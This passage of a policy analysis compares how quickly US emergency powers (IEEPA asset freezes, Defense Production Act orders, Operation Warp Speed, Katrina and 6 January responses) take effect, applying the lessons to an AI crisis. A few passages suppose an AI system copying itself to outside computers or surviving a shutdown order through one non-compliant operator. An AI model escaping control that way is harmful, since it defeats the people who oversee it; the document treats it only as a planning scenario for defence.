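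Carswell was deputy Treasury secretary at the time and had an interest in the sanctions looking successful, though he also gives other reasons for the release, including the war and the approaching end of Carter's presidency. The freeze's direct effect, stopping banks from paying out money, was quick. Its effect on the Iranian government's decisions was slow and is hard to separate from the other events of that year.

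The sanctions on Russia show a similar gap. On the day of the invasion, the Treasury ordered American banks to close the accounts of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, but gave them until 26 March to do it. It also allowed most energy payments to continue until June, and later extended that permission. Many Western companies left Russia without being ordered to, but companies elsewhere kept supplying it. In December 2023, 22 months into the war, Biden threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry, which suggests that the first round of sanctions had not cut off the trade.

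A sanction can succeed despite these leaks by making trade slower and more expensive. But containing an AI system through a shutdown order might require every operator to comply, because a single company that kept running a copy could defeat the order.

### What the Act does not allow

The foreign threat requirement leaves the president a lot of room, because the threat need only come in "substantial part" from abroad. An order can also target people who aren't foreign. In 2001 President George W. Bush dropped the word "foreign" from an order against people who threatened peace in the Western Balkans, which made it possible to target American citizens. But the Act doesn't reach purely domestic transactions. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum, lists IEEPA among the more promising existing powers over AI, though a system that an American company built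 and runs in the United States for American customers would be a difficult target.

Frozen property also still belongs to its owner. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress added a power to confiscate foreign assets, but only in cases such as an armed attack on the United States. Presidents appear to have used it only against Iraq, starting in March 2003.

Since 1988 the Act has barred presidents from using it to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of informational materials such as books and films, and in 1994 Congress extended this exemption to every format and medium. The Act also exempts personal communications that transfer nothing of value. A judge blocked the ban on TikTok downloads after finding that it probably violated both exemptions, because TikTok's users exchange videos and messages.

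In December 1979, President Carter's lawyers advised that he could limit or even stop broadcasts from Iran that might aggravate the hostage crisis, as long as he respected constitutional protections for free speech. Congress has since removed much of that power, and a president who tried to use IEEPA against software that mainly produces text and images might face the same objection that Trump faced over TikTok.

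### The tariff ruling

Before 2025, no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs. Trump did so on 1 February 2025, citing illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and again on 2 April, citing the US trade deficit. He argued that the power to "regulate" imports included the power to tax them. Lower courts disagreed but suspended their rulings during the appeals, so importers kept paying.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The government could not point to any federal law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Act lists eight other things a president may do to imports, including blocking and prohibiting them, and none of these raises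 money. The government argued that a president who can ban imports must be able to tax them, because a tariff is milder than a ban, but the Court held that the two powers differ in kind.

Chief Justice John Roberts also argued that a president needs clear permission from Congress for a measure of such economic importance, and found it "telling" that no earlier president had used the Act to impose tariffs since it was passed in 1977. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, thought tariffs were an ordinary way to regulate imports.

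The ruling does little to slow a freeze or a ban. Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the president's power to impose sanctions is mostly untouched. Roberts's argument would matter more for a new kind of order, since a court could count the lack of precedent against it.

The tariffs and the TikTok ban also show that what a lawsuit can achieve depends heavily on timing. Trump lost both cases in court, but the tariffs on Canada and Mexico were in force for almost a year, while the ban on TikTok downloads never began. A judge blocked that ban 52 days after the order, before it took effect. An order that takes effect on signing, as Carter's did, leaves its targets no time to get a court to block it first. Trump ended the emergency tariffs on the day of the Supreme Court's decision, but a month later he renewed the emergency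 over the trade deficit, according to the Brennan Center's list.

### Emergencies that last for decades

Emergencies invoking IEEPA have lasted more than nine years on average, although a House committee wrote in 1977 that "emergencies are by their nature rare and brief". Those declared in the 1980s lasted an average of four years, those from the 1990s 12 years and those from the 2000s 16 years. The true increase is probably larger, because many of the later emergencies are still in effect.

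Critics see this as a sign that the checks have failed. A 2026 essay in Lawfare, which covers national security law, calls emergency powers "easy to trigger and hard to unwind". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the number of ongoing emergencies has risen steadily since the mid-1980s, and faster in the last two decades. In a typical four-year term, a president declares six new emergencies invoking IEEPA and ends two or lets them lapse. Members of Congress introduced 23 resolutions to end national emergencies of all kinds between 2019 and September 2025, but none ended an emergency without the president's agreement.

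Renewing an emergency can look like a formality. In June 2012 an emergency protecting Russian assets connected with nuclear disarmament lapsed because nobody published the renewal notice in time, and President Barack Obama declared a replacement four days later. The list also includes six emergencies that presidents declared to keep export controls running after Congress let the underlying law expire. Trump renewed the last of these, from 2001, in August 2025, although Congress had passed a permanent export control law in 2018.

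Defenders reply that these declarations are how the sanctions system works. Most modern American sanctions rest on IEEPA, including those on Iran and Russia, and ending an emergency would generally remove the legal basis for the sanctions that depend on it. The 1979 Iran emergency remains in force largely so that the government can resolve who owns the former Shah's disputed assets. Congress has also repeatedly told presidents to use the Act, and Casey and colleagues cite scholars who regard it as a quick way for presidents to carry out what Congress wants. The 1977 reform also partly explains the number of emergencies. In the four decades before it, presidents declared only four under the older law, but they could reuse them for almost anything.

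This is a good argument for a permanent sanctions law, but a weaker one for permanent emergencies. The ARTICLE ONE Act, a Senate bill from 2019, would have ended most emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. It exempted emergencies that relied only on IEEPA, but the same limit could have applied to sanctions without delaying their start. Carter declared an emergency and froze Iran's assets with one signature. Under a 30-day limit, Congress would have had to approve that emergency by mid-December 1979, while the hostages were still in Tehran, and it probably would have done so.

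## Orders to industry under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which Congress passed to supply the Korean War, is the main US law for getting goods from industry in an emergency. A president can sign an order under it as fast as Carter signed the freeze on Iranian assets, but the goods may arrive months later, because the government has to find a company that can make them and that company has to produce them.

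### Three titles

The Act began with seven parts, called titles. Congress let four expire in 1953, including the one that let the government requisition property, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three that remain.

Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and perform them ahead of other work. It also gives the president a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III funds new production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The president generally must first find that certain conditions exist, and Congress normally has to approve purchases and subsidies that exceed $50 million for a single shortfall. Title VII contains the definitions and several other powers, such as gathering information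 from companies and making voluntary agreements with them.

### How a rated order works

Under Title I, a federal agency marks a contract with a delivery date and a priority rating, either DO or the more urgent DX. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) gives a company 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. The company must explain a rejection in writing.

An agency can demand a faster answer from a company in an emergency. The Federal Register's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set the shortest permissible deadline at six hours if the emergency has already happened and 12 hours if it is imminent. These deadlines apply only to the company's answer, not to the work itself.

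By default, a company can refuse a rated order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale. Once it accepts, it must put the order ahead of unrated work when necessary to deliver on time. It must also pass the rating on to its suppliers, so that a missing part doesn't delay the order. Companies that don't comply can face criminal penalties.

Suppose a factory makes 100 machines a week and has 800 on order when the government asks for 300 more. An ordinary order would take 11 weeks to complete:

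(800 + 300) / 100 = 11 weeks

If the factory makes 100 machines a week, a priority rating could get the government its 300 machines in three weeks, and the other customers would wait up to three weeks longer. The rating would not increase the factory's output, so it would not help much if the government needed 30,000 machines, which would take 300 weeks. Someone would have to build more production lines, which is what Title III is for.

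Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, points out that the government regularly uses priority orders for defense procurement, including software. News that a president has "invoked" the Act may therefore mean only that another department can now place such orders, or that the president has made a finding needed for funding. On 11 June 2026, for example, President Trump sent the defense secretary a finding about possible threats to the national defense, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The Pentagon had already been using the Act for decades.

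### Ventilators in 2020

The best-known recent use began in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since 18 March |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Trump lets the health secretary use Title I for medical supplies | 0 |
| 27 March | Trump tells the health secretary to use it on General Motors | 9 |
| 8 April | The health department announces a contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators | 21 |
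| 17 April | General Motors and its partner Ventec ship the first machines | 30 |
| End of August | They complete the order | 166 |

The first order did not include any purchases, and Trump said that day that he would use the power only in a worst case. Some members of Congress urged him to move faster, but if the health department had signed the contract on 18 March, it would have saved three weeks at most. Making the ventilators took the remaining 145 days, 87% of the total. Ordering them in February would have helped more, but officials would have had to accept earlier that an emergency was coming.

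The Act probably did not make General Motors start making ventilators. The company had announced its work with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, a week before Trump's order and was already preparing a plant in Indiana. The priority rating probably helped it get parts, since suppliers also had to put the ventilators first. The contract also guaranteed a buyer, but an ordinary contract would have done the same. By the end of August the spring wave of hospital admissions was long over, and many of the ventilators went into the national stockpile.

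### Infant formula in 2022

In the infant formula shortage, most of the delay came before President Biden invoked the Act. On 17 February 2022 Abbott, one of the country's largest formula makers, recalled several products and stopped production at its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, after reports of bacterial infections in babies. Biden invoked the Act 90 days later, on 18 May. He had the legal power throughout, so the delay was in recognizing the shortage and deciding what to do about it.

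The first priority orders followed within four days. They put Abbott first in line for ingredients such as sugar and corn syrup, and helped its competitor Reckitt obtain filters and other supplies. Such orders help only if a factory is short of the supplies they cover. Abbott's main problem was a closed plant, which it could not reopen until it satisfied the food safety regulator. The plant restarted on 4 June, but flooding stopped it again within two weeks, and it resumed production in July. Some parents still had trouble finding formula that autumn.

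The government also relaxed its import rules and flew in formula from abroad. All of this happened within a few weeks, so we can't infer how much the Act contributed from the date when shelves filled up again. The orders were quick, but they addressed only part of the shortage.

### When the government pays for production

Title III can be even slower, because the government has to choose projects before anyone starts building. In April 2026 Trump found that natural gas capacity was essential to national defense. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department announced $42 million for an unfinished gas pipeline about six months later, on 19 October. The money had been available since July 2025, when Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Act.

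Unlike ventilators, the pipeline was not an emergency project, so officials may have had little reason to hurry. But construction can take a long time even after an award. That October the department also promised up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, a project expected to take two years. Vice President JD Vance announced that the government would use the Act to expand a Texas oil refinery, but the government had not yet given a sum or a detailed plan. Experts doubted that such funding would lower fuel prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

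### Reports from AI developers

Biden brought AI under the Act with an executive order on 30 October 2023. The order used the information-gathering power in Title VII, which does not require companies to produce anything new. Developers of the largest models had to report on training, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

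The order set a 90-day deadline, which fell on 28 January 2024. The next day, Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, described the requirement as about to begin. This was far faster than the 2021 order on identity checks for cloud customers, probably because the reporting rule applied to a few companies, which already had most of the required information.

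Republicans criticized the rule as overreach, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could issue a similar order while the Act is in force. Such an order might speed up detection, which was the slow stage in the Hugging Face breach, but only if companies had to report incidents promptly, in addition to reporting test results.

### The threat against Anthropic

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he would use the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Amodei had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*).

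The Pentagon had originally agreed to the restrictions, but in January Hegseth gave it 180 days to make all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use." The three-day deadline was much shorter than his own timetable, which suggests that he was applying pressure rather than meeting an operational need.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. His analysis depends on what the government would have demanded:

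| Demand | Could the Act compel it? |
|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | Yes, this is an established use |
| Provide Claude without the contractual restrictions | Unclear, though the wording arguably favors the government |
| Retrain Claude to remove its safety guardrails | More doubtful, because this looks like a new product |

The main dispute is whether the government can force a company to supply something it doesn't already make. Some agencies have said it can, but James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to allow this. The regulations partly support Baker, since they let companies refuse such orders unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

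For the second demand, the government could argue that Claude would remain the same model and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The government's best support is the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. But the government has barely used that power since the Korean War, when it rationed metals such as copper and aluminum, so there is little precedent for how far it extends.

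The government would have a weaker case for demanding retraining, though it could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge refused to order. The FBI relied on a much vaguer statute, so the Pentagon would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. But Anthropic could argue that training a model involves editorial choices, and that forcing it to remove the guardrails would violate its right to free speech. The courts have not settled that question.

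Rozenshtein also expects courts to be skeptical when the government claims sweeping power from ambiguous wording, and cites the ruling against Trump's tariffs. Two facts weaken that comparison. This part of the ruling's reasoning had no majority, and the Defense Production Act was plainly written to let the government direct private companies.

If Hegseth had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a court to suspend it. A court can do that within days. Anthropic could have dropped a contract term almost at once, perhaps before a judge ruled, but retraining a model would have taken longer and given the court more time to step in.

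The threat of an order can also be enough to make a company comply, if the company believes it might lose in court. The threat against Anthropic did not settle the dispute, and the Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had already noted that this label was hard to reconcile with the claim that the military needed Claude badly enough to compel access to it.

### A law that keeps expiring

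Most of the Act's powers end on a fixed date unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, or about one every 17 months. The latest renewals have been much shorter than the five- and six-year extensions before them.

| Congress acted | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| November 2025, after the Act had lapsed on 30 September | 30 January 2026 |
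| December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The latest extension is a single sentence in a temporary spending bill, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). As of 5 December 2026, the Act was still in force, with six days left before it expired.

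A lapse in the Act doesn't cancel existing contracts. According to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones during the gap in autumn 2025. They could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already provided for them, but an agency facing a new kind of emergency would be less likely to have such a contract. Congress does not always renew the Act promptly, even during a war. The Act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War.

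A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. Supporters also tried to attach it to the annual defense bill through an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June.

The bill would allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The president can currently issue them whenever he considers them necessary for national defense. The new condition need not add much delay, but officials would first have to agree that an AI incident was serious enough to declare a national emergency.

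## Operation Warp Speed, and why building takes longer than stopping

The Defense Production Act also played a small part in Operation Warp Speed, the US program to develop, buy and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. Developing a vaccine typically takes ten years or longer, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2020). Going from the virus's genetic sequence to an authorized vaccine took 11 months in 2020, faster than for any earlier vaccine. By comparison, the FAA cleared the country's airspace in 2001 about two and a half hours after ordering planes to land.

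### From the sequence to the first shot

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the US, normally has to license a vaccine before a company can market it. In a declared emergency, the FDA can temporarily authorize an unlicensed vaccine.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Scientists release the genetic sequence of the virus | 0 |
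| 16 March | The first human trial begins, of Moderna's vaccine | 66 |
| 15 May | The government announces Operation Warp Speed | 126 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large trials | 199 |
| 11 December | The FDA authorizes Pfizer's vaccine | 336 |
| 14 December | Americans outside the trials get their first shots | 339 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine | 343 |

Legal power caused none of this delay, because the health secretary had made the necessary emergency finding on 4 February.

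Work on the vaccines also began before the program did. NIH (2020), the government's medical research agency, announced the first human trial 60 days before Operation Warp Speed began. According to HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a health department fact sheet, the government had promised money to Johnson & Johnson in March and to Moderna in April. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) explains that, of the program's six companies, only Pfizer took no federal money for development. Pfizer, which won the first authorization, did get a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, but the government announced the order only five days before Pfizer's large trial started. Pfizer might therefore have won authorization in December without the program, though it might have invested less in production.

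### Work done before the virus appeared

Moderna's vaccine took a day to design because researchers had already solved the hardest problems on other viruses. Coronaviruses enter human cells using a "spike" protein, which changes shape in the process. A vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the spike's original shape. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers had found two small changes that hold the spike in that shape. They had worked mainly on the MERS virus, which they treated as a model for related viruses that might appear later.

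They had also tested an mRNA vaccine, which contains genetic instructions that the body's own cells use to make the spike. Factories can produce such a vaccine in weeks, while preparing to make a protein for human use typically takes more than a year. In mice, an mRNA vaccine with the two changes had protected against a lethal dose of MERS.

The team made the same two changes to the new virus's spike on a computer within 24 hours of the release of its sequence, without further experiments. Production for human use began within five days. Measuring from January 2020 therefore leaves out years of earlier work, much as the 205 minutes for Carter's freeze left out the drafting.

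Other parts of the response existed in advance. Johnson & Johnson adapted the technology behind its Ebola vaccine. To distribute the doses, the government used an option in a 2016 contract with the medical supplier McKesson, which had agreed to ship vaccines in a pandemic.

### Running the steps at the same time

A vaccine company usually finishes one step before paying for the next, which limits its losses because many candidates fail and the later steps cost the most. Operation Warp Speed paid companies to start large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running. The Department of Defense's *Operation Warp Speed Accelerated Vaccine Process*, a one-page chart, puts the typical process at 73 months and the accelerated one at 14.

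A simplified example shows where the savings come from. Suppose a vaccine needs four steps:

| Step | Length in months | One after another | At the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials | 4 | Months 0–4 | Months 0–4 |
| Large trial | 5 | Months 4–9 | Months 4–9 |
| Prepare a factory and make doses | 8 | Months 9–17 | Months 0–8 |
| Organize distribution | 3 | Months 17–20 | Months 0–3 |

The serial schedule takes the sum of the steps, while the parallel schedule takes only as long as its longest chain:

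Serial: 4 + 5 + 8 + 3 = 20 months

Parallel: max(4 + 5, 8, 3) = 9 months

No step is shorter, but the first doses are ready 11 months earlier. The two stages of trials still have to run one after the other in this example, because the small trials check that the vaccine is safe enough to give to thousands of people. The trials now determine the finishing date, so spending more on the factory would save no time.

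Building before the trial results arrive raises the risk of waste. If the factory costs $1 billion and the vaccine has a 30% chance of working, a company that builds at once has a 70% chance of losing its money, a loss it could avoid by waiting for the results. Few companies would take that risk alone, but a government might, because 11 more months of a pandemic would cost it far more.

Backing several vaccines makes it likelier that at least one will work. With six candidates, each with an independent 30% chance, the probability is:

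1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

The real candidates' chances of success weren't independent, since all six trained the immune system to recognize the same spike protein. Officials reduced the risk of a shared failure by choosing two candidates from each of three technologies: mRNA, a harmless virus that carries the instructions for making the protein, and the protein itself.

HHS said that running steps at the same time raised the financial risk but not the risk from the product, because no steps were skipped. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit based on questionnaires and interviews with all six companies, mostly supports this. Every company that had begun a large trial by January 2021 had done so before completing its first small one. One company cut its review of the data between trials from a typical six months to three weeks.

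But the companies also took shortcuts. One did no separate animal safety studies for its COVID-19 vaccine, because more than ten earlier studies of the same technology had found no problems. Another didn't take the time to find the smallest effective dose, and acknowledged that it might be giving people more than they needed. Larger doses could have meant fewer people vaccinated while vaccine was scarce.

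### What money could not speed up

Moncef Slaoui, the program's chief adviser, told Simunaci in *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* that his team had separated the parts of the process it could speed up from those it shouldn't. The large trials included several parts that it shouldn't speed up.

Such a trial gives half its volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, then waits for enough of them to fall ill. Ignoring the few cases among vaccinated people, the wait is roughly

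days = n / (p × r)

where n is the number of cases needed, p the number of people given the placebo and r the share of them who fall ill each day. If 15,000 people get the placebo and one in 10,000 falls ill each day, there are 1.5 cases a day, and collecting 150 takes 100 days. Doubling the number of volunteers would halve the wait, which is one reason the trials were so large.

The trials finished sooner because infections surged in the United States in the second half of 2020, which the companies could not control. If the country had suppressed the virus that autumn, showing that the vaccines worked would have taken longer. Pfizer's main analysis included 162 cases in the placebo group and eight in the similarly sized vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162).

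More volunteers would not have shortened the other waits. Pfizer's two doses had to be three weeks apart, and the companies then followed participants for a median of two months to look for side effects. Together these account for about 80 of the 137 days between the start of Pfizer's trial and the vaccine's authorization. The FDA's review took another three weeks.

### Doses promised and delivered

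Congress set aside almost $10 billion for the program. GAO found that the government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. Officials narrowed more than 100 vaccine candidates to 14, and ended up with six. A table by the Congressional Research Service (2020) also lists a seventh, from Merck, which received $38 million for development.

Between March and November 2020, the government signed deals worth $12.8 billion to develop vaccines and buy an initial 600 million doses, before the FDA had authorized any of the vaccines. The contracts limited its potential losses. Pfizer, for instance, would deliver its doses, at $19.50 each, only if the FDA approved or authorized them.

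The program met the deadline in one official document and missed the deadline in another. HHS promised 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, and the first doses arrived on time. In the Department of Defense's chart, all 300 million were due by 1 January. By 31 January, companies had released 63.7 million, which was 21% of that total and 32% of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna were due to provide by the end of March. Slaoui had predicted in May that the program would deliver "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020. BioCentury, a biotechnology publication, described that prediction as roughly ten times too high.

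Production grew slowly because it needed things that were in short supply everywhere. One factory waited four to 12 weeks for materials that usually shipped within a week before the pandemic. Plants that could put vaccine into sterile vials were scarce, as were people who could run the equipment. The government put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, sped up visas for foreign technicians and lent two factories 16 military staff for quality control. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction to expand capacity. By 27 March the government had distributed 180.6 million doses.

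Stopping one of these vaccines took far less work than developing it. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was authorized 334 days after its first federal award. On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention needed only a joint statement to recommend pausing its use while they reviewed six cases of a rare blood clot.

### Messages and materials

A prohibition needs a message and people who will comply with it. Telling 1,000 banks to freeze an account takes hardly longer than telling ten, because they can all read the same notice. A mobilization needs materials, skilled people and physical time, and it usually takes longer the more the government wants. Its length is roughly

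T = S + Q / r

where S is the time before the first item is ready, Q the quantity needed and r the number produced per day. For the ventilators, S was only nine days from the contract, and making the rest took another 136. For the vaccines, S alone was most of a year.

| Measure | Kind | Time from order or approval to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze of Iranian assets, 1979 | Prohibition | 10 minutes |
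| Guarantee for SVB's depositors, 2023 | Mobilization | 19 minutes |
| Closure of US airspace, 2001 | Prohibition | 2.6 hours |
| First TARP payments to banks, 2008 | Mobilization | 25 days |
| 30,000 ventilators, 2020 | Mobilization | 145 days |
| First vaccine shots, 2020 | Mobilization | 213 days from the program's launch |
| Cutting off supplies to Russia's military industry, 2022 | Prohibition | Incomplete after 22 months |

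Most of these cases fit the rule, but the guarantee and the Russian sanctions don't. The guarantee was quick because the FDIC didn't have to make anything first. The first vaccine shots came only three days after authorization because, according to the Department of Defense, Pfizer had begun making its first 100 million doses during the trials. A stockpile makes a mobilization look fast because the slow work comes before the order. Once the stockpile runs out, the speed depends on production again.

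The sanctions were slow because the trade was spread across many companies, some in countries that had not joined the sanctions. On 11 September, by contrast, one agency could reach nearly every airliner by radio. Stopping a scattered activity also takes investigators and equipment, which a government needs time to assemble.

### Defenses that do not exist yet

Some defenses against an AI crisis would require mobilizing people and equipment. If an AI system spread to outside computers, for example, a government might need tools to find the copies, experts to remove them, and backup systems for hospitals or power companies. If the government started preparing only after the first alarm, the equipment and trained staff would probably take weeks or months to arrive, judging by past emergencies.

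Copying a finished program takes almost no time, unlike manufacturing vaccines, so Q / r would be close to zero for software. Someone would still have to write and test the program, and thousands of organizations might have to install it. If testing were rushed, a faulty repair could shut down the systems it was supposed to protect.

Governments would therefore have to use prohibitions to gain time. In 2020, distancing and closures had to slow the virus for nine months before the first Americans outside the trials could get a vaccine. A shutdown order that held an AI system back for a week would not be enough if the permanent defense took three months to build.

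Preparation could shorten that gap. A government could sign contracts in advance with options it can exercise in an emergency, as the US government did with McKesson, and pay for several defenses at once. Deciding what to prepare for is harder. Corbett and colleagues want researchers to study the 24 other virus families known to infect humans, so that a new virus would again resemble one they already understood. No comparable list exists for AI failures, so planners would have to guess at several possible failures and accept that much of the work might go unused.

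## Cases where the power existed and the response was still late

In four American emergencies, officials acted late even though they already had the legal power they needed and, in at least one case, a written plan.

| Emergency | From | To | Total | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | The storm reaches Louisiana | The president orders in about 7,000 more regular troops | 5 days | Decision |
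| COVID-19 testing, 2020 | The FDA authorizes the only test | The FDA lets other laboratories use their own | 25 days | Authorization |
| Attack on the Capitol, 2021 | The police ask for troops | The first troops arrive | 3.5 hours | Decision and authorization |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | The second crash | The FAA grounds the plane | 85 hours | Decision |

Each total starts from a clearly dated event, so it leaves out any earlier warnings. For the 737 MAX, those warnings turned out to matter more than the 85 hours counted.

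### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina came ashore on the morning of 29 August 2005, and the levees protecting New Orleans failed the same day. President George W. Bush had declared an emergency in Louisiana two days earlier, at Governor Kathleen Blanco's request, so the federal government could already send help. It also had a National Response Plan less than a year old.

After a five-month investigation, the House Select Bipartisan Committee on Hurricane Katrina published *A Failure of Initiative* (2006). During the hurricane response, officials disagreed about who should ask for help and who should command it.

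Under American disaster policy, a governor normally requests specific things and federal agencies supply them. On Monday evening Blanco told Bush that she needed everything he had, and federal officials later complained that this was too vague to act on. An annex to the federal response plan allowed agencies to send supplies and rescuers in a catastrophe before a state had worked out what to request, but Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, never invoked it. He did not declare Katrina an "incident of national significance" until Tuesday, although a federal disaster official had seen the flooded city from a helicopter on Monday evening.

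The argument over command lasted longer. Governor Blanco commanded Louisiana's National Guard, and President Bush commanded the regular troops. Late on Friday the White House asked her to agree to a single commander for both, and she refused. The Insurrection Act, an old law on using troops inside the country, allowed Bush to take over the Guard without her consent, but he chose not to override a governor. On Saturday he sent the extra regular troops under their own commander and left the Guard with Blanco, an order he could have given on Monday.

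### The test that only one agency could make

The FDA authorized a COVID-19 test developed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on 4 February 2020, the same day South Korea approved a commercial one. Two days later, a CDC scientist doing final checks found that the kits might fail up to 33% of the time, according to an NPR investigation described by G2 Intelligence. The kits were already boxed. That rate would normally have stopped the shipment, but the CDC sent thousands of faulty tests to 48 public health laboratories, BuzzFeed News reported. Within days, the laboratories found that some of the chemicals in the kits didn't work.

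*CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) attributes the faulty kits to poor internal controls at the CDC. The whole country had to wait for the CDC to fix them because of how the FDA regulated other laboratories' tests. Many hospital and university laboratories could develop their own tests, and in normal times the FDA rarely made them apply for permission first. But once the health secretary had made his emergency finding on 4 February 2020, the FDA expected any laboratory testing for the new virus to get an emergency authorization. The same finding later helped vaccines reach the public quickly.

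The FDA dropped this requirement for qualified laboratories on 29 February. Around the same time, it told public laboratories they could use the CDC's kit without the faulty part. Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies came at a 'cost'* describes weeks in which no authorized alternative existed.

The CDC had a legal test, but it didn't work, so the CDC was delayed at implementation while other laboratories were stuck at authorization. Either problem alone would have done less damage, but according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, no single federal body oversaw everyone involved in emergency testing. *CDC Whistleblower Identified the Fatal Flaw in Testing Years Ago*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that a scientist named Lanciotti had warned years earlier against relying on the CDC for all testing early in an outbreak. The government set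 up a task force on faster testing in 2019, but POGO found no indication that it had taken up the warning.

### The National Guard on 6 January 2021

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. The times below come mainly from the Pentagon's timeline and from Major General William Walker, who commanded the National Guard in Washington.

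| Time | Event | Minutes since first request |
|---|---|---|
| 1:49 p.m. | The Capitol Police chief, Steven Sund, asks Walker for troops | 0 |
| 3:04 p.m. | Acting Defense Secretary Christopher Miller approves mobilizing the city's whole Guard | 75 |
| 4:32 p.m. | Miller approves sending troops to the Capitol | 163 |
| 4:35 p.m. | Walker gets the order, according to the inspector general | 166 |
| 5:08 p.m. | Walker gets the order, according to Walker | 199 |
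| 5:20 p.m. | The first troops arrive, according to Walker | 211 |

Washington, D.C. has no governor, so its National Guard answers to the president, who has delegated control to the defense secretary and the army secretary. Walker had troops ready and thought they could have reached the Capitol in about 20 minutes. But in memos of 4 and 5 January, Miller and Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy had restricted what he could do without their approval. The legal power to send the troops still existed, but Walker, who took the call, no longer held it. On 11 September, by contrast, Sliney could give the landing order himself.

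Investigators still disagree about who was to blame. Walker told the Senate that the Pentagon had held back help for hours. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Defense's Role, Responsibilities, and Actions* (2021) concluded instead that officials "did not delay or obstruct" the response, according to *Pentagon Didn't Delay Aid to the Besieged Capitol on Jan. 6* (2021). In the inspector general's account, McCarthy called Walker at about 3:05 and 4:35, which would make Walker responsible for some of the delay.

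Colonel Earl Matthews, who was Walker's lawyer that day, disputed the findings at length in *The Harder Right* (Matthews, 2021), accusing the inspector general of inaccuracies and faulty analysis. Matthews (2024) told a House hearing that Army Lieutenant General Walter Piatt had argued on a conference call against sending the Guard because uniformed troops at the Capitol would look bad. Piatt denied mentioning "optics", but Matthews listed at least 13 people who he said had heard him use the word.

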